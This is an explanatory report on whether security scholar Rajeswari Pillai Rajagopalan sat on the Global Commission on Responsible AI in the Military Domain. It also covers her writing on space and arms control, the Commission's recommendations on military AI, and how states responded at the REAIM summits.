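# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and India's position

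## Who is Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, and did she sit on the Global Commission?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security scholar who writes on space, nuclear weapons and military technology. She works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is an expert body that the Dutch government launched in 2023. The Commission's own documents do not support the description of her as one of its commissioners.

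Military AI is a wider subject than autonomous weapons. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention once activated. Armed forces also want AI for other tasks. The Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul lists command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics (REAIM, 2024). *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers a similar range, with separate headings for logistics, simulation and organisational support. A treaty confined to LAWS would not cover a program that sifts intelligence, even though such a program can shape a commander's decision to fire a weapon.

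REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2024) describes the series as a platform for all stakeholders, not governments alone. Each summit produced a non-binding document that states could endorse to show political support. The latest document drew less support than the two before it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Kenya is due to host a fourth summit in Nairobi, according to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026).

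The Commission grew out of the first summit. The Dutch foreign ministry asked HCSS to run the Commission's secretariat, and from July 2024 the members met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. They published their final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), in September 2025, and HCSS says the Commission's activities ended that month.

### Career

Rajagopalan started out as a research officer at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi. From 2003 to 2007 she was an assistant director in India's National Security Council Secretariat. She later moved to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank, where she headed the Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative and later directed the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. The World Economic Forum's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, a profile from her earlier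 ORF years, also lists lectures at Indian military colleges.

Rajagopalan was technical adviser to the UN Group of Governmental Experts on preventing an arms race in outer space from July 2018 to July 2019, according to The Diplomat's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*. Of her appointments, this one bears most directly on her views about rule-making. Such groups bring together a limited number of government experts to look for common ground before any wider negotiation. The group ended without agreeing on a report, and she returns to the reasons in her later writing.

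She also wrote a weekly column for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, from 2018 to 2024, on subjects including submarines, missile tests, the border with China, satellites and India's defence ties. In 2020 she co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for an Indian government review of science policy. She has worked on similar subjects since moving to ASPI. In November 2025 she discussed that year's May crisis between India and Pakistan, and the drift towards limited conventional war between nuclear powers, in the Stimson Center's *Lessons from the May India-Pakistan Crisis* (2025). Her expertise in arms control and Asian strategy would have made her a plausible candidate for the Commission.

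### The membership record

The final report lists a chair (Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea), 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. Rajagopalan is not among them. She is also not among the outsiders the report thanks, who include contributors to its policy notes and the people and ministries that commented on drafts in 2025.

The commissioner from India was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who works on reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward. According to his HCSS profile, he also served on an Indian government task force on defence applications of AI. Commissioners gave their own judgement and did not speak for governments.

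Rajagopalan could have joined the Commission early and left before the final report came out, since its listed membership changed. The secretariat's membership page, HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map*, lists Marietje Schaake as a European commissioner, but she does not appear in the final report. However, the map does not list Rajagopalan as a commissioner or an expert adviser, and no announcement of her appointment has come to light.

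Her own biographies also suggest that she did not sit on the Commission. ASPI's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, an undated speaker's biography that covers her move to the institute, does not mention the Commission, although it lists a nine-month non-resident fellowship in Perth and a visiting professorship in Taiwan in 2012. FEPS's *Rajeswari (Raji) Pillai Rajagopalan*, a shorter biography from a European policy foundation, does not mention it either. The two share much of their wording and probably derive from one text, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. Still, someone who lists a nine-month fellowship would be unlikely to leave out a seat on an international commission.

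The record doesn't support calling Rajagopalan a commissioner, though it doesn't rule out an informal role. She could have spoken at one of the symposia the Commission held with local specialists on several continents, or advised a member privately, without being mentioned in the report. Even then, she would not be responsible for the text, because the Commission assigns responsibility for its views and recommendations to the chair and commissioners and expressly excludes its expert advisers. The recommendations are therefore not evidence of her views, which have to be drawn from her own writing.

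### Rules for space

Rajagopalan has developed her ideas on rule-making most fully in her writing on space. The central text is a working paper for an initiative of the US Council on Foreign Relations. It covers the failure of the UN expert group in 2019 and the Artemis Accords, the American-led agreements on lunar exploration that opened for signature in October 2020. The paper is undated, but she cannot have finished it before then.

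The 1967 treaty keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space but, as Rajagopalan points out in *The Outer Space Treaty*, it does not effectively limit counter-space capabilities, such as missiles that destroy satellites and jamming and hacking that disable them. The wording also leaves room for evasion, because some governments take "peaceful uses" of space to mean non-military uses while others take it to mean non-aggressive ones, a looser reading that makes much military activity lawful. The expert group she had advised ran into the same trouble, as the major powers did not agree on what a space weapon is, what counts as an armed attack in space, or how the right of self-defence applies there.

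Her long-term goal is binding law. She wants states to extend the treaty's weapons article to conventional arms, including land-based anti-satellite weapons, and to define its vague terms. Because political disagreement blocks that for now, she would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, such as notifying other countries before a launch, which make a state's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. States would start with measures they can all accept and move on to harder commitments as trust grows. She also suggests a compromise between advocates of treaties and advocates of voluntary measures, in which an expert group would draft legally binding confidence-building measures.

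One of her examples fits this plan badly. She suggests that states might first pledge not to test or deploy weapons in space, and only later promise not to interfere with one another's peaceful activities. But a pledge on space weapons requires a definition of a space weapon, which the major powers had failed to agree on. Launch notification illustrates her case better, since a government can announce a launch without that definition.

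She cares as much about who drafts a rule as about what it contains. Her main example is the European Union's proposed code of conduct for outer space, which asked states to avoid creating long-lasting debris, take steps against collisions and give notice of launches and risky re-entries. She considers its substance unobjectionable, but China and India opposed it because they had no part in developing it. The EU later recognised the mistake and consulted more widely, but by then, she writes, "the damage was already done". She concludes that a drafting process should include emerging powers and developing countries from the start. She concedes that this leads to a weaker text but thinks it is worthwhile because states comply more readily with rules they helped to write.

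For the same reason, she defends the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, even though it had held no significant negotiations for more than two decades. It works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Many smaller states value that veto, and she doubts that they would accept another forum for a space security agreement. Her argument is in tension with her view that disagreement among the great powers is the biggest obstacle to any space regime, because including more states in the drafting does not remove that disagreement. Early inclusion can satisfy a government that objects to being shut out, but it does much less to sway one that understands the proposed rule and still wants the weapon.

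If negotiation fails altogether, she expects countries to fall back on deterrence, and each country that does so to push others to follow. In her May 2021 column *Space Security Governance*, Rajagopalan warned that space could become an active theatre of war. In columns from September and October 2023, she called for a definition of "responsible behaviour" in space and for an approach to space security based on consequences. In April 2024 she defended a resolution by Japan and the United States, vetoed by Russia, against placing weapons of mass destruction in space.

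### AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk

Her most direct treatment of military AI appears in *Future Warfare and Technology* (Rajagopalan, 2022), a collection of 18 essays that she edited for ORF and the journal *Global Policy*. Her introduction starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that the purpose of war stays the same while technology changes the means. She adds that uneven technological progress among states has influenced their debates on global rules. The closing essay, which she wrote with her ORF colleagues Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan, applies these ideas to cyber operations, AI, nuclear weapons and space.

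The three authors describe a legal dispute over LAWS without taking a side. Critics doubt that such weapons can distinguish civilians from military targets or avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military aim, both of which are required by international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. They also question whether the weapons would pass the legal review that states must give new arms. Supporters reply that machines could replace soldiers in the most dangerous tasks, and that a lack of emotion might reduce harm to civilians. They add that a blanket legal verdict is premature because some settings, such as combat at sea, contain few civilians.

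The essay is firmer about why regulation has stalled. A UN expert group on LAWS adopted guiding principles in 2019, which critics found vague. Some states wanted binding law and others opposed it, and both camps criticized compromise proposals for doing too much or too little. Rajagopalan and her co-authors trace such deadlocks to geopolitical rivalry, and they name the lack of consensus among major powers as the most significant barrier to new rules. Their practical advice resembles hers on space. They recommend political agreements first, along with hotlines between military offices, exchanges of information and including private companies in the discussion. They regard voluntary norms as useful, but expect them to work less well once a state's core interests are at stake.

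The essay's most detailed account of danger concerns nuclear weapons. Command and warning systems increasingly depend on digital networks and satellites, which adversaries can attack by cyber means. New technologies also make a surprise attack harder to detect in time. A government that fears losing its leadership or its ability to retaliate then has reason to adopt riskier plans, such as launching its missiles on warning of an attack instead of waiting for impact. A state with a small arsenal may build a larger one and set off an arms race. The essay lists AI among the technologies that raise these risks, but it does not examine what would happen if a military gave AI a role in nuclear decisions. Its detailed examples concern cyberattacks and the loss of satellites.

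Rajagopalan and Patil (2024) return to autonomous weapons in their introduction to *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, a second collection, with 13 essays. They note a "growing chorus" for a global ban on LAWS but observe that several countries are racing to deploy such technologies. They do not join the call for a ban. Commenting on researcher Laura Bruun's chapter about AI and accidents in war, they stress that militaries need to understand the risks more deeply to comply with the law and keep humans accountable.

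Her own chapter in that book is about China's nuclear build-up and hardly mentions AI. Because China publishes so little, she uses Western estimates, reporting a rise from about 290 warheads in 2019 to roughly 410 in 2023. From India's standpoint, she worries most about missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, such as the DF-26, which has a range of 4,000 kilometres. Indian commanders could not tell which warhead an incoming missile carried, and if they assumed it was nuclear, they might answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one. She proposes regular talks among India, the United States and their partners to agree on red lines and state them publicly.

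This is the same kind of danger as in the 2022 essay, where leaders under attack have little time and poor information. It connects her nuclear work to her interest in notification, hotlines and declared limits, which all reduce guessing in a crisis. The link to military AI is looser. AI could plausibly add to the confusion she fears, but in these texts she makes the point about missiles, satellites and computer networks.

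In her journalism, she also writes about AI as an object of trade rivalry, as in an April 2024 column on American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) page *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* lists dozens of her articles from 2022 to 2024. Many of the titles concern space, China or India's defence partnerships, and none refers to REAIM or to rules for military AI.

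## What did the Global Commission do, and what did it recommend?

The Commission (GC REAIM) met for about a year, then published advice on military uses of AI, from recruitment software to nuclear command. Its central demand is that people remain responsible for an AI system at every stage of its life. Most of the advice is voluntary, and states would carry out much of it inside classified programmes that outsiders cannot inspect.

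### How the Commission worked

The Dutch foreign ministry wanted the Commission to improve understanding among the many groups that work on military AI, and gave it an initial term of two years. HCSS lists three subjects for the Commission's report: what responsible military AI means, what people need to consider at each stage of a system's life, and which forms of governance could encourage good practice. Byung-se Yun became chair in 2024. HCSS supplied a secretariat of three, including Sofia Romansky, the penholder for the final report.

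Members first met in person in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2024, with help from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Meeting Washington DC* (2024). They met again in Seoul that September, around the time of the second summit, then in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in November and in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Their last meeting was in The Hague on 24 and 25 June, according to HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025).

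Outsiders commented on the draft in two rounds. The first, in February and March 2025, was a "red teaming" exercise, in which reviewers look for weaknesses. The second, in July and August, was a "silent procedure", the diplomatic term for a process in which a text stands unless someone objects in time. GC REAIM thanks reviewers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a Stockholm peace research institute and several other organisations, along with ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. It lists no Indian, Chinese or American ministry. This is a weakness by the standard Rajagopalan applied to the EU's space code, although individual commissioners came from all three countries.

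Before the final report, the expert advisers wrote 19 policy notes with funding from the British foreign ministry. They chose their own topics, and the notes do not represent the Commission's views, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*. HCSS summarises the first six, in which James Johnson wrote about AI and escalation between nuclear powers, and Vincent Boulanin urged caution about putting generative AI into weapons. The final report proposes a database of military AI capabilities, using a template from another note by Ariel Conn and colleagues.

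The Commission also sent its views to the UN Secretary-General under resolution 79/239, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 with 159 votes in favour. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* contains no concrete proposals because members were still debating them. Only "a number of" commissioners and experts, for example, called AI in nuclear command structures a red line. The submission also lists obstacles to any agreement, including secrecy about defence technology and a lack of trust among states, companies and international organisations.

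### Responsibility by design

The final report takes its title from the idea of responsibility by design. GC REAIM defines this as building ethical and legal compliance into an AI system from the earliest stage of development and throughout its lifecycle, and into the institutions that use it. The reasoning is that an operator in combat cannot repair biased training data or a badly designed screen, so the people who can fix such faults have to do so earlier.

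The commissioners sort military AI into 12 activities to decide where this matters most. Seven are non-operational: policy, human and legal resources, research and testing, procurement, training, logistics, and medicine. The other five directly support missions: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, human augmentation, and cyber and information operations.

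They rate each activity as low, moderate or high on four criteria:

- how far the use differs from civilian AI;
- whether a failure could kill people or cause other serious damage;
- how much the system depends on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following fixed rules;
- whether a fault could spread to other systems.

Command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations are the highest priorities. Intelligence software ranks beside weapons because its mistakes can pass into a command system and from there into an attack. Medicine ranks lower despite its high safety rating, because military and civilian medical AI are so similar. The ratings come from members' discussions, and the commissioners give no formula for combining them.

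### Risks and opportunities

AI could strengthen or weaken international security. It might detect an attack sooner and give leaders more time to think, but it might also speed up military operations, leaving leaders less time and giving nuclear powers more reason to strike first. AI could help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements, but widely available models could also help armed groups acquire weapons. In 2025, the commissioners described the possibility of machines escaping human control as speculative.

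The main concern during armed conflict is AI's effect on human judgement. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, and anchoring bias pulls later judgements towards a first estimate. Commanders who rely on a program for long enough may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. But AI can also sort through intercepted messages, make training more realistic and help relief workers find civilians or safe routes.

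In their submission to the UN, the commissioners suggested that AI could make targeting more accurate and so potentially reduce harm to civilians. They are more cautious in the final report, where they find little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets has this effect.

GC REAIM is less careful elsewhere. It warns against judging AI by what the technology could "potentially do", yet many of the benefits it lists are possibilities of this kind. It also treats a "war bias" in autonomous weapons as established. The footnote cites a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues about language models in military and diplomatic decisions, which is weak support for a general claim about weapons.

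Outside war, the main concern is surveillance. Armed forces that help with policing or border control may use facial recognition or predictive software, and a wrong match could lead them to use lethal force without proper evidence. The commissioners also list the energy and minerals AI consumes among its drawbacks.

### Who answers for harm

The commissioners hold that responsibility always lies with people and institutions, and that nobody can transfer it to a machine. They use "responsibility" to mean both having a duty to make sure something happens and being answerable afterwards. Because many people shape a military system, the commissioners expect developers, buyers, commanders and operators to share responsibility for it.

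GC REAIM then sets out who is legally responsible for violations. A state is responsible for violations attributable to it, even if an autonomous system carried out the decision. An operator can face prosecution for war crimes, but a court must still establish the operator's state of mind. Commanders are responsible for crimes by people under their control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The commissioners insist that this doctrine concerns relations between humans, so a court should not treat a program as a soldier under command. Companies have no direct liability under international law, although they are increasingly expected to exercise due diligence.

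Under these rules, an unintended attack on civilians may go unpunished. Suppose a commander relies in good faith on a program that has passed every test, and a hidden fault leads to such an attack. The state may be responsible, but the commander may not have the state of mind that a war crime requires, and international law does not apply directly to the manufacturer. The commissioners ask states to identify everyone's role and keep records that an investigator can follow. These steps would make it easier to find out who made the mistake, but would not create a penalty for it.

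### Principles and recommendations

The Commission's detailed advice falls under three guiding principles. First, the development and use of military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. Second, developers and armed forces must follow structured design and testing processes throughout a system's lifecycle, so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. Third, institutions must give the people who build and use these systems the training and tools to make informed choices.

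The second principle places ultimate responsibility on operators, which is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' statement elsewhere in the report that end-users may have little capacity to correct faults in a system. The commissioners also do not define a "critical" decision.

The five core recommendations are:

1. Base military AI on applicable international law and ethical principles, and turn these into guidelines that identify unlawful uses.
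2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the lifecycle, with suitable training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, armed forces, industry and civil society, which could start from a yearly REAIM meeting and later join the UN system.
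5. Create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build up their skills.

The nuclear recommendation is the most specific, but its wording is inconsistent. The commissioners call for a binding agreement, then say that states could pursue the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can usually change a policy declaration more easily than leave a treaty. The recommendation is also narrow, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch after a false alarm from an AI warning system would still have made a human decision.

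According to GC REAIM, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already made such commitments. Its footnote cites documents covering all of them except Russia. India, which also has nuclear weapons, is not on the list.

Outside their five core recommendations, the commissioners propose a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They think it succeeded because it focused on one way that a war neither side wanted could start. The proposal resembles Rajagopalan's compromise for space, which would make confidence-building measures legally binding. AI is a harder case, however, because both crews can see a near-collision at sea, while a software fault may be visible only to the side that owns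 the system.

### A targeting program from design to retirement

Decision-support systems are programs that analyse data and recommend actions to commanders. Singapore's armed forces, for example, have been testing one that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. A hypothetical program might combine drone video with intercepted messages, rank buildings as possible targets and estimate civilian deaths. GC REAIM's advice would apply to such a program at each of nine lifecycle stages, which it borrows from the standards body of the IEEE, an engineers' association, though it does not work through such a case itself.

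**Before development**, the state defines the program's purpose and limits. Legal and ethical experts identify the relevant rules and plan how the project will meet them, while commanders set out how they intend to use the program.

During research and development, developers check the training data for bias and tampering, work with future users and record their design choices. They could also make the program flag morally hard choices for a person to decide, or show evidence against its own recommendation. The state conducts a legal review, which Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only gives advice. The commissioners think weapons reviews alone may be insufficient, and ask for wider legal, ethical and operational evaluations before deployment.

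During procurement, the state checks that the program and its data meet military needs. It can also use the contract to require the company to show early on how it has reduced the risks.

Developers test the program in varied conditions and compare its error rates across protected groups. States should pay for enough testing that decision-makers can trust the program as much as they trust comparable equipment without AI.

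**Education and training.** Training should teach commanders and operators where the program fails and how automation bias works. It should also preserve skills they might lose by relying on the program.

During **political and strategic preparation**, political leaders and senior commanders learn the program's limits and likely failures. The state also adapts its rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may use force.

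**Operational command.** Commanders decide whether the program suits a particular operation. They also watch for data drift, a growing mismatch between the data the program learned from and current conditions. The program goes back for testing after significant updates.

In tactical use, an officer might see a building at the top of a program's target list, with an estimate of two civilian deaths. If new video then shows more people going inside, anchoring bias could keep the officer's own estimate close to two. The commissioners want a person to decide whether the expected harm is excessive, and want the program to alert its operators to unexpected threats to protected people. But they set no minimum time for the decision and no maximum error rate, so an officer with a minute for each target could follow the procedure and still do little more than approve the list.

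**Review, reuse or retirement.** The unit studies how the program performed. After an unexpected result, commanders investigate whether the unit used the program as intended and reconsider whether it is suitable. The state then updates, reuses or retires the program, and wipes its data if it goes out of service.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether a government has followed some of the recommendations, such as publishing a military AI strategy, making a declaration on nuclear weapons or joining a yearly dialogue. But a state could do all three without changing how its forces behave.

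The measures that most directly affect civilians are much harder to check, because test results, legal reviews and records of individual attacks will mostly stay secret. The commissioners acknowledge that secrecy makes other countries' military technology difficult to verify. They suggest that states assess their own readiness and review one another's, and that an expert network keep a repository of AI incidents. Both would depend on what governments chose to disclose. The report sets no deadlines for states, and it often calls for action in "demonstrable" ways but rarely specifies who should receive the proof.

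The commissioners also leave the main dispute about autonomous weapons open. Two of them, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Stuart Russell, called for bans in 2023 in work that the report cites, O'Connell in an article on the law and ethics of such weapons and Russell in *Nature*. The report restates existing legal limits and notes growing support for a mix of prohibitions and regulations, but it does not recommend a ban. It also does not choose between a framework treaty and a non-binding "soft law" scheme. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for a varied group to agree on one text, but it also means that a government could accept the whole report without taking a side in a dispute that has divided states for years.

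### The UN launch

The Netherlands and the Commission presented the report in New York on 16 October 2025, alongside a meeting of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the report's practical guidance and clear explanation of the technology in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025). She also welcomed the proposals for a permanent dialogue and for binding human control over nuclear weapons.

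However, she credited the report with more than it contains. She listed a ban on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously among its red lines. The commissioners quote a UN advisory body that wanted such a ban, but do not include it in their own recommendations.

The other speakers were favourable too, according to the UN's summary of the GC REAIM event. Michael Horowitz, a commissioner, said all states should be able to support the recommendations. Giacomo Persi Paoli, an expert adviser, said they included plenty for governments to do at home. South Korea's ambassador, Si-jin Song, favoured a gradual approach that included groups outside government. The praise is weak evidence of the report's quality, since two of these speakers had worked on it and the South Korean government had supported the Commission.

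Nakamitsu urged the Commission to make implementation its priority, although according to HCSS the Commission's activities had ended the month before. She also asked states to consider which recommendations they could take forward at the UN. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, said the Netherlands had already submitted another draft resolution on military AI.

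## What did states agree at the REAIM summits, and did they follow the Commission's advice?

States agreed on three political documents, each more detailed than the last and none legally binding. They could respond to the Commission's final report only in the 2026 document, because the report came out a year after the Seoul summit. States that endorsed the 2026 document accepted much of the Commission's advice on building, testing and supervising military AI at home. But the document leaves out human control of nuclear weapons, which about 60 states had endorsed in Seoul.

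### The Hague: the Call to Action

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) lists 25 points and invites governments, companies and researchers to support them. The first 16 mostly state shared views on the opportunities and risks of military AI. The other nine call for action, such as writing national strategies, running training courses and sharing lessons. Supporters also promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI.

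Supporters recognise that armed forces may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. They also ask for human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity. The document does not mention nuclear weapons, legal reviews or confidence-building measures.

The United States and China both endorsed it, according to Courthouse News. The United States also launched a separate text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Dutch foreign minister welcomed the American initiative in his closing speech (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*).

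### Seoul: the Blueprint for Action

REAIM's Blueprint for Action has 20 paragraphs in three parts. In the part on peace and security, endorsers recognise that AI could make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements. They recognise that it could also contribute to an arms race, cause miscalculation or lower the threshold for conflict. They say five uses may deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

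In the same part, endorsers stress the need to prevent states and armed groups from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. They also want people to keep control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording closely follows a commitment that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in a 2022 working paper, quoted by SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute.

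This passage is broader than the Commission's later recommendation because the word "informing" arguably covers an AI warning system as well as the order to launch. But the Blueprint creates no legal duty, and the Commission wanted a binding commitment.

In the part on responsible use, endorsers affirm that AI applications must comply with international law and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. They call for "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but they don't define "appropriate". A government could therefore say it followed the Blueprint whether it required an officer to approve every strike or let an officer set a weapon's limits in advance.

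Endorsers of the Blueprint commit to further discussions on measures such as rigorous testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training, but they do not promise to test their systems. They "encourage" states to develop legal review procedures and confidence-building measures, but do not name any such measures. The word "commit" appears three times in the Blueprint's paragraphs, each time about dialogue or cooperation.

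Legal review would be difficult even for a willing government. Manoj Harjani points out in RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does not explain how to do it. A missile is also easier to review than a general-purpose technology that a military uses in many systems.

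The part on future governance deals mainly with process. Endorsers want a shared understanding of the technology, help for developing countries, and more discussion of how armed forces collect, store, exchange and delete data. They ask for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that keeps up with changes in the technology. They also want REAIM to complement other efforts, including the American declaration and UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

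Compared with the Call to Action, the Blueprint adds nuclear control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, legal review, confidence-building and the list of high-impact uses, but it drops the Call's point about the limits on an overseer's time and capacity.

The Blueprint does not ban any use of AI, set deadlines, or provide money or an institution to carry it out. RSIS's Harjani proposed that the summit's co-hosts lead working groups and that endorsing states contribute so that the Commission could support the work. He was still suggesting working groups in July 2026, after the Commission had closed.

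The Blueprint does not set out what kind of risk assessments states should make or how they could take confidence-building measures. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that it did both, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. In the same article, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made a better case for the Blueprint, calling it an incremental step and warning that many countries might not take part if the process moved too fast.

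### A Coruña: Pathways to Action

The third summit's document, Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. The Seoul document only encouraged states to develop legal review procedures, while Pathways to Action asks them to conduct the reviews. It also asks armed forces to build testing into procurement and to link each system to the uses for which they tested it. Under that advice, a program that had passed its tests on tanks in open desert would need further testing before a commander used it in a city.

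Endorsers want armed forces to keep audit trails, report incidents and set out clear chains of command. They suggest that each government name a coordinator, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They say decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. The right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the system's function and its operators, including their training and fatigue.

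The Pathways text also suggests confidence-building measures. States could share their national policies and review methods, hold joint exercises, visit one another's centres of excellence and arrange crisis communications. These resemble the hotlines and information exchanges that Rajagopalan and her co-authors recommended in 2022. The measures are all voluntary, and states need share information only "where consistent with national security". Even risk assessment before deployment is only something for states to "consider".

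### The Commission's five recommendations

Endorsers of the Pathways text "take note" of the Commission's report and adopt its central idea of responsibility by design. In their February 2026 commentary for RSIS, Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find that the text reflects all three of the Commission's guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. A comparison of the text with the report broadly supports their finding, although the text contains traces of two of the three recommendations they consider missing.

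| The Commission's recommendation | In Pathways to Action |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on law and ethics | Mostly present, but without guidelines that identify unlawful uses |
| Binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | Absent; the text never mentions nuclear weapons |
| National policies that guarantee human responsibility | Present, and the most detailed part of the text |
| Permanent international dialogue | No permanent body, though the text calls on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue work with industry |
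| Central expert network | No central network, but support for regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories |

The regional centres and hubs could do some of the work the Commission wanted from its expert network, but without a central coordinator. Harjani and Liu suggest that governments are wary of creating new international bodies because of the cost of running them.

The nuclear omission departs from the Commission's advice and retreats from what states agreed in Seoul. Harjani and Liu argue that nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. As evidence, they cite a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on.

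That explanation is incomplete, because several of these states had already accepted the principle. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in 2022. The leaders of China and the United States also agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, though they signed no formal agreement. A government may accept the principle and still reject a particular resolution or a binding rule.

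Opponents of nuclear weapons may also have pressed for the subject to be dropped. UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina attended five regional consultations that REAIM's organisers held in 2025. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, she writes that a number of states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, worried that the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons could legitimise them, while representatives from other regions saw AI and nuclear risk as a "low hanging fruit" for further work. Neither account shows why the drafters left nuclear weapons out of the 2026 text.

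### How many states endorsed each document

States can join a document after a summit closes, so the number of states listed depends on the date. The official South Korean figure for the Blueprint comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), published two days after the summit. The closing-day figure for A Coruña comes from Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

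| Document | Count at or near the close | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 60 (Hoekstra) | 58 in September 2025 (GC REAIM) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 (Lee); 61 (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | 63 in September 2025 (GC REAIM) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 (Waldersee) | 40 by 26 February (RSIS); 45 by July (RSIS) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

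Support fell much more than attendance between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Representatives of 96 nations went to Seoul, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, and 85 states attended in A Coruña. Later endorsements have narrowed the gap in support. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated official list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 states, including three with nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom).

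Sources also conflict about China. Waldersee's summary of the earlier summits implies that China endorsed neither document, but Lee, Courthouse News and RSIS report that it backed the Call to Action in 2023.

### Why support fell

Harjani and Liu attribute the drop partly to **great-power rivalry**, pointing to worsening relations between China and the United States. Brekelmans described the problem to Reuters as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. China's absence alone cannot explain the drop, because China also stayed out in 2024, when about 60 states endorsed the Blueprint.

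The American position did change. The Biden administration held a meeting of the states behind its Political Declaration in November 2024, and they formed three working groups. All efforts to advance the declaration paused after the administration changed in early 2025, according to Harjani's July 2026 commentary for RSIS. The United States had therefore pulled back from its own initiative on military AI about a year before it declined to endorse the A Coruña text.

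**Strained relations between the United States and Europe** may have discouraged other governments from signing. Several unnamed attendees and delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about transatlantic ties had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention fears that the United States would annex Greenland, along with disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

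The list of endorsers is mixed evidence that transatlantic tension discouraged states from endorsing. Well over half of the 45 states are European, so the tension did not keep most of Europe away. Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American military protection, are missing, but the list does not include reasons. Brunei, which had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, is also missing, and transatlantic tension is unlikely to be the reason.

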